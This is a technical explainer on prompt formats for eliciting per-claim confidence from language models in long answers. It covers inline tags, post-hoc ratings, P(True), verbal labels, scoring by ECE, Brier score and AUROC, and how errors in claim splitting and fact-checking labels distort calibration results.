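# Prompt formats for eliciting per-claim confidence from language models in long answers

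## Ways to ask for a confidence on each claim, and how the ratings are scored

When a large language model writes a paragraph or more, the answer usually contains both true and false statements, and the false ones are as fluent as the true ones. Since 2022, researchers have been asking models to attach a confidence to what they write, so that a reader, or a program that uses the answer, can tell which parts need checking. In a long answer, the natural unit to rate is the claim, or atomic claim, which is a short, self-contained statement that carries one piece of information and can be checked on its own.

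A verbalized confidence is one that the model states in its output text, as a number or in words. According to *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), its main practical advantage is that it needs only the model's text output. Many widely used models are closed, meaning that their developers hide the token probabilities and internal activations that other confidence estimates depend on.

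### Why one score for the whole answer fails

Here is a short biography of the kind a model might write:

> Mary Anning was an English fossil collector from Lyme Regis. She discovered the first complete plesiosaur skeleton, and the Geological Society of London elected her a fellow. She died in 1847.

It makes five claims: that Anning was an English fossil collector, that she came from Lyme Regis, that she discovered the first complete plesiosaur skeleton, that the Geological Society elected her a fellow, and that she died in 1847. Four are true, but the fellowship claim is false because the society admitted no women in her lifetime.

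Suppose a model ends a paragraph of five claims with a confidence of 0.8. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) observe in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* that this number could mean either an 80% chance that the answer is entirely correct or certainty that the answer is 80% correct. These two quantities can differ widely. If each claim independently had a 0.8 chance of being true, the expected share of true claims would be 0.8, but the chance that all five were true would be 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

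Huang and colleagues remove the ambiguity by replacing the single number with a distribution. In one of their methods, the model grades its own answer several times on a scale such as 0 to 5, and the share of gradings at each level becomes the confidence that the answer is correct to that degree. The distribution still doesn't show the reader of the biography that the problem is in the claim about the Geological Society.

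Averaging can also completely hide calibration errors on individual claims. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) scores a whole response by averaging the confidences of its claims, and distinguishes calibration at that level from calibration on each claim. If a model rates the four true claims about Anning at 0.75 and the false one at 1.0, the average is 0.8, exactly the share of true claims. The whole-answer score therefore looks perfect even though the model gave its highest confidence to the only false claim.

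One answer can also contain different kinds of errors. *DECK* (2026), a taxonomy of model errors whose experiments use short answers, gives the example of a biography that repeats a common misconception in one claim and makes up obscure dates in others. A model might well repeat the misconception every time someone asks but give different dates each time. A method that catches the made-up dates could miss the misconception, and a single score for the biography would not distinguish the two kinds of error.

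*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) represents an answer as a set of claims $c_1, \dots, c_N$. Each claim $c_i$ has a confidence $p_i$ between 0 and 1 and a label $z_i$, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The formats below differ in how they get the $p_i$.

### The biography in each format

**Inline tags.** An inline tag is a confidence score that the model writes next to each sentence or claim while it writes the answer. The prompt can be as short as: "Write a short biography of Mary Anning. After each sentence, put a score from 0 to 10 for how sure you are of its facts." The output might look like this (the scores here and below are invented for illustration):

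> Mary Anning was an English fossil collector from Lyme Regis. (confidence: 10) She discovered the first complete plesiosaur skeleton, and the Geological Society of London elected her a fellow. (confidence: 7) She died in 1847. (confidence: 9)

In *LOVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use a prompt of this type and have the model enclose each number in markup tags so that a script can extract it. They chose sentences over atomic claims because sentences need no extra splitting step and are easier for people to read. The drawback is that one score may cover both a true claim and a false one, as the 7 does in the second sentence above. Asking for one claim per sentence, or for a list of claims with a score on each, can avoid this but makes the prose somewhat worse.

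Zhang and colleagues call this free-form tagging. They also describe a variant, iterative tagging, in which the text is fixed in advance. The model receives the question and one sentence at a time, together with the earlier sentences and the scores it gave them, and scores the current one. This lets researchers compare several models on identical sentences. Despite its name, iterative tagging is closer to the next format, because the answer already exists when the scoring starts.

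**Decomposition followed by a rating of each claim.** A post-hoc rating is the confidence the model gives for a claim in a separate step, after the answer is finished. First, a model splits the answer into claims, using a prompt such as "List every separate fact in this paragraph, each as a sentence that makes sense without the others." The model then rates each claim in response to a prompt such as "How likely is it that this statement about Mary Anning is true? Reply with a number from 0 to 100. Statement: The Geological Society of London elected Mary Anning a fellow." The reply might be "45".

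The rating step comes in several versions:

- *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* uses one call per claim, with the topic supplied as context and a scale from 0 to 10.
- The prompt in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) hands the model the whole numbered list at once. For each item the model writes one to three sentences of reasoning and then a score from 0 to 100.
- Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, test a shortcut in which a single call both splits the paragraph and scores each claim as it comes off. They call this "in-line" confidence. Despite the name, the answer is complete before the first score appears, so it counts as a post-hoc rating.

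A rating of 0 means different things in these prompts. Zhang and colleagues tell the model that 0 means a sentence is probably incorrect. In the shortcut prompt that Jiang and colleagues adapted, 0 is for claims so obscure that hardly anyone could know them, such as the birthday of a little-known person. A model that followed the second instruction literally would give a low score to a true but obscure claim, and the usual measures would count that score as an error because they treat every rating as a probability of truth.

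**P(True)** is the probability the model gives to the answer "True" when asked whether a claim is true. The prompt asks for a one-word answer, as in "True or false? The Geological Society of London elected Mary Anning a fellow." Before it answers, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The confidence is the probability of "True", whichever word the model then outputs. If the confidence is 0.3, the reply will most often be "False".

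The probability of the original sentence does not directly measure a model's confidence in the claim, because token probabilities reflect uncertainty over ways of phrasing a claim as well as over the claim itself (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022, *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*). "She came from Lyme Regis" and "Lyme Regis was her home town" split the probability between them, so each may be unlikely as a string even if the model always names the right town. Asking for "True" or "False" replaces the many possible phrasings with a single choice.

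P(True) in this form requires access to token probabilities. When the developer hides them, Jiang and colleagues ask the same question ten times and use the share of replies that are "True". This requires only text output, but ten replies allow only eleven distinct values, so ties between claims are common. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* runs P(True) both on the bare claim and with the topic or surrounding passage attached. The bare version keeps other claims from influencing the judgement, while the added context helps to identify who or what the claim is about.

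A **verbal label** is a confidence phrase chosen from a fixed list. The prompt is the same as for a post-hoc rating, except that the model picks a phrase instead of giving a number. For the fellowship claim, it might reply "Less than even". *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Each is listed with a range of probabilities one tenth wide, and the model returns only the phrase. The paper's prompt rates answers to multiple-choice questions, but it doesn't depend on that format, so a claim can replace the answer.

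Scoring a label requires converting it to a number, and the conversions differ. Jiang and colleagues assign a single percentage to each of six phrases. "Almost certain" means 100% in their list and 90 to 100% in the ten-phrase list, while "Less than even" means 40% in their list and 40 to 50% in the ten-phrase list. The difference matters most at the top of the scale, where a model that calls a false claim "almost certain" is off by the maximum possible amount under the first list and by somewhat less under the second.

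Other conversions from phrases to probabilities come from data. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) uses two. One is based on a social-media survey in which 123 people said what such phrases mean to them. The other uses the model's own accuracy on held-out questions where it chose each phrase. This second method will make the labels look better calibrated, because it corrects them with accuracy data that a user who only prompts the model doesn't have.

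**Free hedges.** A hedge is a free expression of doubt inside a sentence. The prompt might say: "Write a short biography of Mary Anning, and make clear in the text where you are unsure." The result reads like ordinary prose:

> Mary Anning was an English fossil collector from Lyme Regis. She discovered the first complete plesiosaur skeleton, and I believe the Geological Society of London elected her a fellow, though I am not sure of this. She died in 1847.

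Here the doubt applies only to the claim about the fellowship, not the one about the plesiosaur, a distinction the sentence-level tag could not show. Hedges can also include numbers. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) train a model to write statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance of..." within long text.

Confidence expressed in free wording is hard to score. A scorer has to assign a value to "I believe" and decide whether the four claims with no hedge express full confidence or say nothing about confidence. Zhang and colleagues leave such methods out of their comparison because free expressions do not suit automatic numerical evaluation. Band and colleagues call the writing calibrated if readers who rely on it can make calibrated predictions about related questions. Another line of work measures faithful calibration, which is how well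 the wording matches the model's own certainty, regardless of whether the claim is true.

The formats might give the following ratings for the biography. The inline column repeats the sentence scores, and the label column uses the ten-phrase list.

| Claim | True? | Inline tag (0–10) | Post-hoc rating (0–100) | P(True), ten samples | Verbal label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English fossil collector | yes | 10 | 99 | 1.0 | Almost certain |
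| Came from Lyme Regis | yes | 10 | 95 | 1.0 | Almost certain |
| Discovered the first complete plesiosaur skeleton | yes | 7 | 85 | 0.9 | Highly likely |
| Fellow of the Geological Society | no | 7 | 45 | 0.3 | Less than even |
| Died in 1847 | yes | 9 | 88 | 0.9 | Highly likely |

### What each format costs

Studies often compare these formats with self-consistency, which computes confidence as the share of freshly sampled answers that support a claim, without asking the model to state a confidence. For example, a researcher has the model write ten more biographies of Anning and checks each claim in the original against them. If three of the ten mention the fellowship, that claim scores 0.3. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* cautions that agreement among samples is not necessarily independent evidence, because they all draw on the same model knowledge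 and the same prompt.

The call counts below are for the five-claim biography and include the call that writes it. They assume one call to decompose the biography into claims and, for self-consistency, one call for each check of a claim against a sample.

| Format | Model calls | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Inline tags | 1 | text |
| Post-hoc rating, splitting and scoring in one call | 2 | text |
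| Post-hoc rating, whole list in one call | 3 | text |
| Post-hoc rating or verbal label, one call per claim | 7 | text |
| P(True) from token probabilities | 7 | token probabilities |
| P(True) from ten replies per claim | 52 | text |
| Free hedges | 1, plus a way to interpret them | text |
| Self-consistency with ten fresh answers | 62 | text |

The number of calls is only a rough guide to running time, because a P(True) call produces a single word, a rating with written reasoning produces several sentences, and a fresh biography takes a whole paragraph. In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, P(True) and numerical ratings took 30 minutes for 500 samples, while the consistency methods, with 20 fresh answers each, took 1.3 hours. Zhang and colleagues report that free-form tagging ran about 20 times faster than LUQ, a sampling method for long text, on 792 prompts. Their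 tagging model was specially trained, but the time is saved by writing the answer and the scores in one pass, so an untrained model that follows the same format saves as much.

Some formats work only with models that expose token probabilities. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* tests only open models, partly because its version of P(True) needs these probabilities. Results for that version may therefore come from a different and often smaller set of models than results for the text-only formats.

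### Calibration and discrimination

Once each claim has a rating and a truth label (some labels are wrong), we can ask two separate questions about the ratings.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of claims that are true at that confidence. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims it rates at 0.7 are true. Discrimination is how well the ratings rank true claims above false ones. Halving every rating would make a well-calibrated model poorly calibrated but wouldn't change its discrimination, which depends only on the order of the ratings.

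The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE: the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of claims with similar confidence. With $n$ claims sorted into groups (bins), where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ claims,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|.$$

Here acc(b) is the share of true claims in the bin and conf(b) is their average confidence. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

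The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - z_i)^2.$$

The Brier score needs no bins, and lower is again better. It reflects both calibration and discrimination, so it is a sensible single measure, but a poor score alone doesn't show which of the two is the problem.

Discrimination has its own measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The name comes from a plot, but the quantity has a plainer meaning: the chance that a random true claim is rated above a random false one, with ties counting half. With $T$ the set of true claims and $F$ the set of false ones,

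$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|T|\,|F|}\sum_{i\in T}\sum_{j\in F}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[p_i > p_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[p_i = p_j]\Bigr).$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Some studies replace the true/false label with a graded truth score, usually because they rate sentences, which can be partly true. The second sentence about Anning is half right, so a fact-checker using a 0 to 10 scale might give it a 5. These studies often report the Spearman correlation, which compares the ranking of items by confidence with their ranking by truth score and runs from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). ECE and the Brier score can also be used, with the graded score in place of the 0 or 1. Zhang and colleagues use ECE-M, a variant from Huang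 and colleagues that averages the calibration errors at each level of correctness, weighted by how often each level occurs.

### Two raters, ten claims

The measures can diverge widely. For example, suppose two raters assess the same ten claims, eight of which are true. Rater A gives every claim a confidence of 0.8, while Rater B gives each true claim 0.95 and each false claim 0.75.

| | Rater A | Rater B |
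|---|---|---|
| Rating of the eight true claims | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Rating of the two false claims | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.19 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.1145 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

All of Rater A's claims fall in one bin, with confidence 0.8 and accuracy 0.8, so the ECE is 0. The Brier score is (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.16. Each of the 16 pairs of a true and a false claim is tied, so the AUROC is 0.5.

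Rater B's ratings fall into two bins. The eight claims rated 0.95 are all true, a gap of 0.05, and the two rated 0.75 are both false, a gap of 0.75. The ECE weights each gap by the bin's share of the claims, which gives 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.19. The Brier score is (8 × 0.05² + 2 × 0.75²) / 10 = 0.1145. The AUROC is 1 because the true claim has the higher rating in all 16 pairs of one true and one false claim.

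Rater A has a perfect ECE and Rater B a poor one, but Rater B is more useful for finding the two errors. Removing every claim Rater B scored below 0.8 leaves the eight true claims and no false ones, while Rater A's ratings give no reason to check one claim before another. ECE therefore doesn't measure how well a rater separates true claims from false ones. Rater A is better for estimating how many of the ten claims are true, because its ratings imply eight, which is correct, while Rater B's imply 9.1.

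Rater B's fault is also easier to repair than Rater A's. A user who has some claims labelled true or false can learn that Rater B's 0.75 means "false" and replace it with a lower number. Replacing numbers can't help Rater A, which gives true and false claims the same rating. Common repairs of this kind also have limits. Temperature scaling, which Tian and colleagues apply, raises the probabilities to a fitted power and renormalizes them. With two outcomes, this can never move a rating from above 0.5 to below it, so Rater B's false claims would still be rated above 0.5.

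The same ten claims show why an ECE reported without its method deserves some suspicion. Rater B's 0.19 depends on putting 0.75 and 0.95 in separate bins. With a single bin, the ECE drops to 0.11, the gap between Rater B's average confidence of 0.91 and accuracy of 0.8. With two bins of five claims each, it is 0.16. Studies also compute ECE differently. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, while Tian and colleagues describe an ECE built on squared gaps, which would be 0.1145 for Rater B. Small differences in ECE between papers therefore mean little, and comparisons within one paper are safer.

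The Brier score depends on the share of claims that are true. A rater who gives every claim that share as its confidence scores 0.16 when 80% of the claims are true and 0.25 when half are. A score of 0.17 would therefore be worse than this rater's when 80% are true, but much better when half are.

AUROC avoids that problem, but studies commonly pool the claims from all answers before computing it, which can inflate it. Suppose a model rates all ten claims in a famous person's biography at 0.95 and all ten in an obscure person's at 0.6, and that nine of the first ten and five of the second ten are true. The AUROC within each biography is 0.5, because all its claims have the same rating, but over the pooled claims it is 0.74. The model has distinguished an easy topic from a hard one, which is somewhat useful but won't help a reader who has only one of the two biographies.

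### Origins in short answers

Most of this work began with two papers from 2022. In one, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to follow its answers to arithmetic questions with a confidence, either a number or a word such as "medium", which they called "verbalized probability". The training labels were the model's actual accuracy on each type of question. After the model was trained only on addition and subtraction, its stated numbers had a lower mean squared error (the Brier score) than the token probabilities of its answers on questions with several right answers (0.220 against 0.374), but a higher one on multiplication and division (0.155 against 0.104).

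Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) two months later. Their models, the largest with 52 billion parameters, proposed an answer and then judged whether it was true or false. P(True) was poorly calibrated and hovered near 50% with no examples in the prompt, but became reasonably calibrated with a few worked examples. On short answers, showing the model several of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped.

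Tian and colleagues then asked models to state their confidence without any training or examples. They tested 2023 chat models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two versions of Claude, on three sets of short factual questions. The stated confidences were typically better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling the models. For gpt-3.5-turbo on TriviaQA, ECE was 0.140 with sampling and 0.068 with stated confidences.

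They also compared a one-stage prompt, which asks for the answer and its probability together, with a two-stage prompt, which asks for the answer first and the probability afterwards. The two-stage prompt nearly doubled that ECE, to 0.131. When the prompts asked for two guesses instead of one, the ECEs were nearly equal (0.050 and 0.047). In longer text, inline tags and post-hoc ratings correspond roughly to these one-stage and two-stage prompts.

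All of these papers worked mainly with one answer per question. Tian and colleagues left long answers to future work and suggested breaking them into a sequence of short questions, which is roughly what happens when an answer is split into claims and each claim is rated. From 2024 on, Jiang and colleagues and others used the claim as the unit. As late as 2026, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* used an audit of 100 biographical claims to examine whether behaviour on short answers persists at the claim level.

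It may not carry over unchanged. Kadavath and colleagues found that models judge their own answers less well than answers written by others, and suggested that a model's own answers may lie close to its boundary between true and false. A trivia question fixes what the answer is about, but in a biography the model also chooses which facts to mention, so it later rates only claims that were already plausible enough for it to write.

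## How claims are separated and checked against the facts

All the calibration and discrimination measures require each claim to be labeled true or false. Researchers can't prepare these labels in advance, because a model that writes freely can mention facts no test author listed. They therefore split each finished answer into claims and check every claim against a source, and they now usually use another language model for both steps. Mistakes in either step affect the measured results.

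### The FActScore pipeline

Most studies follow a procedure from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They had three systems write biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. A language model split each biography into atomic facts and human annotators corrected the splits. A second group of annotators consulted Wikipedia and marked each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant. If $A_y$ is the list of facts in answer $y$ and $C$ is the knowledge source, the score of the answer is

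$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbf{1}[C \text{ supports } a].$$

*FActScore* uses "supported" rather than "true" because sources conflict and readers trust different ones. Its definition assumes that whether the source supports a fact is beyond debate, that every fact counts equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. These assumptions hold reasonably well for biographies checked against Wikipedia. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of *FActScore*, keeps the same steps and assumptions.

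Human labelling cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also automated it. Their program retrieves Wikipedia passages for each fact, then gives a model the passages, the fact and the question "True or False?". Without the passages, the prompt is almost identical to P(True). When ChatGPT checked its own biographies without them, it accepted 90% of the facts, although human annotators had found support for only 58%. With the passages, it accepted 65%. A checker without evidence relies on what it learned in training, so it will accept any misconception it shares with the model under test.

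The best automatic versions came within two percentage points of the human score, but a close total is weak evidence that individual labels are correct. Labelling ChatGPT's facts at random would give a score of 50%, only 8 points from the human score. Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel in a total, but they generally don't in a calibration study, because each label is paired with the rating of its own claim.

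Later studies follow the same general procedure but change some of the steps. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) uses one model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, to split answers into claims, discard subjective ones and grade the rest. Zhang and colleagues skip the splitting and have GPT-4o grade whole sentences. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) uses VeriScore, a successor to FActScore that extracts only claims it classifies as verifiable.

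| Study | Unit | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | claim | Wikipedia | supported, not supported, irrelevant |
| Bouchard and colleagues | claim or sentence | the subject's Wikipedia article | yes or no |
| Zhang and colleagues | sentence | Wikipedia, or ten Google results | 0 to 10 |
| Amatya and colleagues | verifiable claim | ten web search results | supported or unsupported |

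Prompts for splitting answers into claims have also become stricter. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026) limit each claim to 15 words and have the splitter replace pronouns with names. For models that write out long reasoning before answering, they recommend splitting only the final answer, since the reasoning would add many intermediate claims.

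### How reliable the splitting is

The splitting step was accurate in a manual check by Bouchard and colleagues. Two of them reviewed 410 claims from 15 answers and found that all but one (99.8%) were faithful to the original answer. The splitter had missed only three claims. Thirteen of the faithful claims, about 3% of the total, made no sense without the surrounding text. For example, a model might give "She died in 1847" a low rating only because it couldn't tell who "she" was.

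An answer can have more than one faithful list of claims. Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers and got identical lists for fewer than half of them. Some lists contained bare song titles as claims, or the same claim twice in almost the same words. Overlap can also be intentional. The splitting prompt that Bouchard and colleagues use includes an example that turns one sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins into eight claims, including that he was the Command Module Pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, and that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. If the first of these were false, all three would be, and one mistake would count three times.

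### How reliable the labels are

Labelling is the weaker step, partly because of how the pipeline defines a false claim. The confidence prompt asks how likely a claim is to be true, while the checker tests whether a particular source supports it. Bouchard and colleagues instruct their grader to answer "No" when the article contradicts a claim or doesn't mention it. A true detail about Mary Anning that her Wikipedia article leaves out would therefore count as an error.

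Min and colleagues looked at 30 facts that annotators had marked as not supported, all written by a system with web search. Specific Wikipedia sentences contradicted 13 of them. For another seven, the annotators inferred an error because a page that should have mentioned the fact didn't. Five were subjective, three were the annotators' own mistakes, and the last two came from an irrelevant search result and an inconsistency within Wikipedia.

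The source used to check claims can affect the results more than the choice of model. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked biography claims against Wikipedia alone, the share of supported claims fell by about twenty percentage points. Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Changing the source doesn't change the claims or any confidence ratings attached to them, so the same model could appear well calibrated with one source and badly overconfident with the other.

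Several groups have compared automatic labels with human ones or with a second model:

- Zhang and colleagues had two annotators grade 312 sentences from 50 answers, following the same instructions as GPT-4o. The Spearman correlation between GPT-4o and the annotators' average was 0.88, and between the two annotators it was 0.91.
- Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade samples of 400 units, half of them marked correct by Gemini and half incorrect. The two graders agreed on 89 to 92% of claims and on 82 to 85% of sentences.
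- In *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark of claims from peer reviews, automatic labels matched the human consensus on 90.3% of 300 claims, with almost no difference between objective and subjective ones.
- Amatya and colleagues labelled 300 claims themselves, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts, and VeriScore matched their consensus on 84%.

The first two results don't rule out some grading errors. Spearman correlation depends only on order, so a grader that scored every sentence two points lower than the humans did would still correlate perfectly with them, while making every model look overconfident. Gemini and GPT-4o read the same article, so both will reject a true claim that the article omits, and comparing their grades won't reveal the error.

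The VeriScore audit is the most informative of the four for calibration because it measures errors separately for accepted and rejected claims. Where both annotators agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so about one in three rejected claims was actually supported.

Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. The two annotators in that audit agreed on only 78% of the claims. Min and colleagues reported agreement between 88 and 96% on the easier task of checking biographies against Wikipedia. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) looked for bad labels in existing fact-checking benchmarks by focusing on examples where a model disagreed with the human label. People reviewed the resulting 344 of 1,749 examples and found problems that included ambiguous statements and labelling errors.

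### Sentences or claims

Rating whole sentences takes less work than rating individual claims, but many sentences are only partly true. In the study by Min and colleagues, ChatGPT's biographies averaged 4.4 facts per sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

Under strict yes-or-no grading, a sentence that mixes true and false claims counts as false. Bouchard and colleagues report that in Gemini-2.5-Flash's biographies, 72% of claims but only 46% of sentences were correct. A model that assigned 0.72 confidence to every claim and every sentence would be well calibrated on claims but overconfident by 26 percentage points on sentences.

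A graded truth score is fairer to half-true sentences, but it makes the confidence rating ambiguous. A rating of 5 out of 10 could reflect uncertainty about the whole sentence, or high confidence that one half is right and the other wrong. If the fact-checker also gives the sentence a 5, the rating counts as perfect in both cases, but the reader can't tell from it which half to distrust.

Scoring claims instead of sentences avoids this problem, and graders agree more often about claims. The extra step of splitting the text seems worthwhile when the goal is to judge how well a model's confidence scores separate its true statements from its false ones. Sentence scores make more sense in marked-up text for readers, where a score after every claim would be clutter.

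### Why a thousand claims are not a thousand tests

Claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. If a model writing a biography confuses two people with the same name, most of its claims will be wrong. Min and colleagues found that facts later in an answer were less accurate, and suggested that this is partly because earlier errors carry forward.

Figures from Bouchard and colleagues show roughly how strongly errors cluster within sentences. Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote about five claims per sentence. If each claim had an independent 72% chance of being correct, about 19% of sentences (0.72⁵) would be entirely correct, but 46% were. Variation in sentence length explains some of the difference, but errors occurring together probably explain much of it.

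Suppose a study has 1,000 claims from 50 answers, 20 in each. A standard correction from survey sampling gives the number of independent claims that would carry the same information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of claims, $m$ the number per answer, and $\rho$ the correlation between the labels of two claims in the same answer. With $\rho = 0.2$, a value chosen for illustration, the 1,000 claims give about as much information as 208 independent ones. If 80% of them are true, the 95% margin of error on that share grows from ±2.5 to ±5.4 points, which can easily hide small differences between prompts. Resampling whole answers instead of single claims when computing the interval accounts for this correlation.

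### How label errors pass for overconfidence

More data narrows the margin of error but doesn't correct wrong labels. If a model rates 100 claims at 0.95 and 95 of them are true, it is perfectly calibrated on them. But if the checker rejects four of the true claims because it can't find the evidence, the measured accuracy is 0.91 and the model appears overconfident by 0.04. A model that really got nine claims wrong would produce the same numbers, so no one can distinguish the two cases from the ratings and labels alone.

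More generally, let $a$ be the share of claims in a bin that are true, $e$ the share of true claims that the checker rejects, and $g$ the share of false claims that it accepts. The measured accuracy is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)g,$$

which is lower than the real accuracy by $ae - (1-a)g$. When most claims are true, the first term dominates. The table shows the measured ECE of a rater who gives every claim the true share as its confidence, and whose real ECE is therefore 0.

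| Share of claims that are true | Checker rejects 5% of true claims | Checker also accepts 5% of false claims |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.045 | 0.040 |
| 70% | 0.035 | 0.020 |
| 50% | 0.025 | 0 |

A spurious ECE of 0.045 is large for this field. Tian and colleagues compared one-stage and two-stage prompts on short answers and found a difference of 0.063.

The problem also grows as models improve. If 90% of claims are true and the checker rejects 5% of those, about a third of the apparent errors are the checker's mistakes. If 98% are true, the proportion rises to about 70%. *DeepFact* (2026), a paper on fact-checking long research reports, likewise describes noise in human labels as a growing bottleneck as models improve.

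Real checkers may well do worse than the 5% in the table. VeriScore accepted 35% of the claims in biographies by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. If the audit's rates apply to these claims, about 57% of them are true (0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35). The estimate is rough because the audit pooled six versions of the model and its rates leave out claims the annotators disagreed on. On this estimate, a version of the model whose ratings correctly averaged 0.57 would look overconfident by 22 points.

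Label errors can improve a rater's measured calibration. Rater B, who gave true claims 0.95 and false ones 0.75, had an ECE of 0.19 and an AUROC of 1. Suppose there are 100 claims, 80 of them true, and the checker wrongly rejects four of the true ones. The measured accuracy of the claims rated 0.95 then drops from 1 to 0.95, which matches their rating. The ECE improves to 0.15, but the AUROC falls to 0.92 because four claims with high ratings now count as false.

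Bad labels can change which method appears best. This happened in *AtomCite* (2026), a study of systems that check claims against cited pages. Its automatic labels for naturally occurring errors disagreed with a blind human audit in 65% of one sample and 37% of another. Under those labels, a checker that read only the extracted text seemed better than one that looked at the page image, partly because the text-only checker's false alarms coincided with the wrong labels.

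Comparing prompts on the same claims with the same labels reduces the risk from label errors but doesn't remove it, because the same errors can make an underconfident prompt look better calibrated than it is and a calibrated prompt look worse. Researchers could estimate the label error rates and correct for them by hand-checking a sample of both accepted and rejected claims, which they can't do by measuring agreement between two automatic graders.

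## Rating the claims of a finished answer: comparisons on the same claims

The fairest way to compare two rating prompts is to run both on the same claims with the same truth labels. Differences in the results then can't come from easier answers or a stricter fact-checker. Such studies usually include self-consistency as a baseline. Zhang and colleagues did a similar comparison on fixed sentences, but the comparisons below use separate claims.

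### Rating during the split or afterwards

In 2024 Jiang and colleagues compared several confidence methods on answers by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B. Each model wrote five answers about each of 100 people from the FActScore set and 100 subjects from PopQA, a dataset of varied and often difficult subjects. The model split its five answers about a subject into claims and merged them into one list of distinct claims. Each combination of model and dataset had over 2,000 claims on average. GPT-4-Turbo labelled the claims against the subject's Wikipedia page, and the researchers dropped those it classed as subjective.

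The study's "in-line" scores come from the call that splits the finished answer into claims, and its post-hoc ratings come from a later call for each claim. The table gives the AUROC for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B, in that order. It includes a third dataset, Natural Questions, from the paper's appendix.

| Method | FActScore biographies | PopQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score given during the split | 0.54 / 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.51 / 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.54 / 0.67 / 0.54 |
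| Rating in a later call | 0.75 / 0.70 / 0.68 | 0.62 / 0.64 / 0.66 | 0.54 / 0.45 / 0.47 |
| P(True) from ten replies | 0.61 / 0.76 / 0.58 | 0.61 / 0.64 / 0.57 | not reported |
| Self-consistency with ten answers | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.83 | 0.79 / 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.68 / 0.75 / 0.74 |

On biographies and PopQA, scores given during the split were barely better than guessing, and later ratings were clearly better. Jiang and colleagues conclude that combining the two steps hurts the ratings. However, the prompts in their appendix differ in much more than timing:

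| | During the split | In a later call |
|---|---|---|
| Response | a number from 0 to 1 | one of six phrases, each with a percentage |
| Lowest value means | very obscure | no chance of being correct |
| Text in view | the whole paragraph | the claim and the subject's name |
| Claims per call | all | one |

Any of these differences could explain the gap. The most likely cause seems to be the definition of the lowest value, which refers to obscurity rather than truth. The paragraph could also matter, because it asserts every claim the model has to rate. This split-and-score prompt worked badly in the experiment, but that doesn't show that asking later is better.

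The order reverses on Natural Questions, which is another reason for caution. GPT-4's scores during the split reached 0.67, while its later ratings fell below 0.5, so they tended to rank false claims above true ones. The labels were also worse on this dataset, with more true claims marked false. The printed prompt for the later rating introduces the claim as information "about a person", which would be confusing if the researchers used it unchanged for other subjects. GPT-3.5's two results on this dataset are identical to three decimals on both reported measures, so one row may be a copying error.

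P(True) was better at finding false claims than its AUROC suggests. Jiang and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve for false claims, which is roughly the average share of flagged claims that are false as a reader flags claims from the lowest rating up. For GPT-4 on PopQA, P(True) and the later ratings had almost the same AUROC, but P(True) scored 0.59 on this second measure and the ratings scored 0.42. Self-consistency with ten answers scored 0.57. When GPT-4 kept replying "False", the claim usually was false, even though P(True) did not rank the remaining claims especially well.

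### Three ways to ask about one claim

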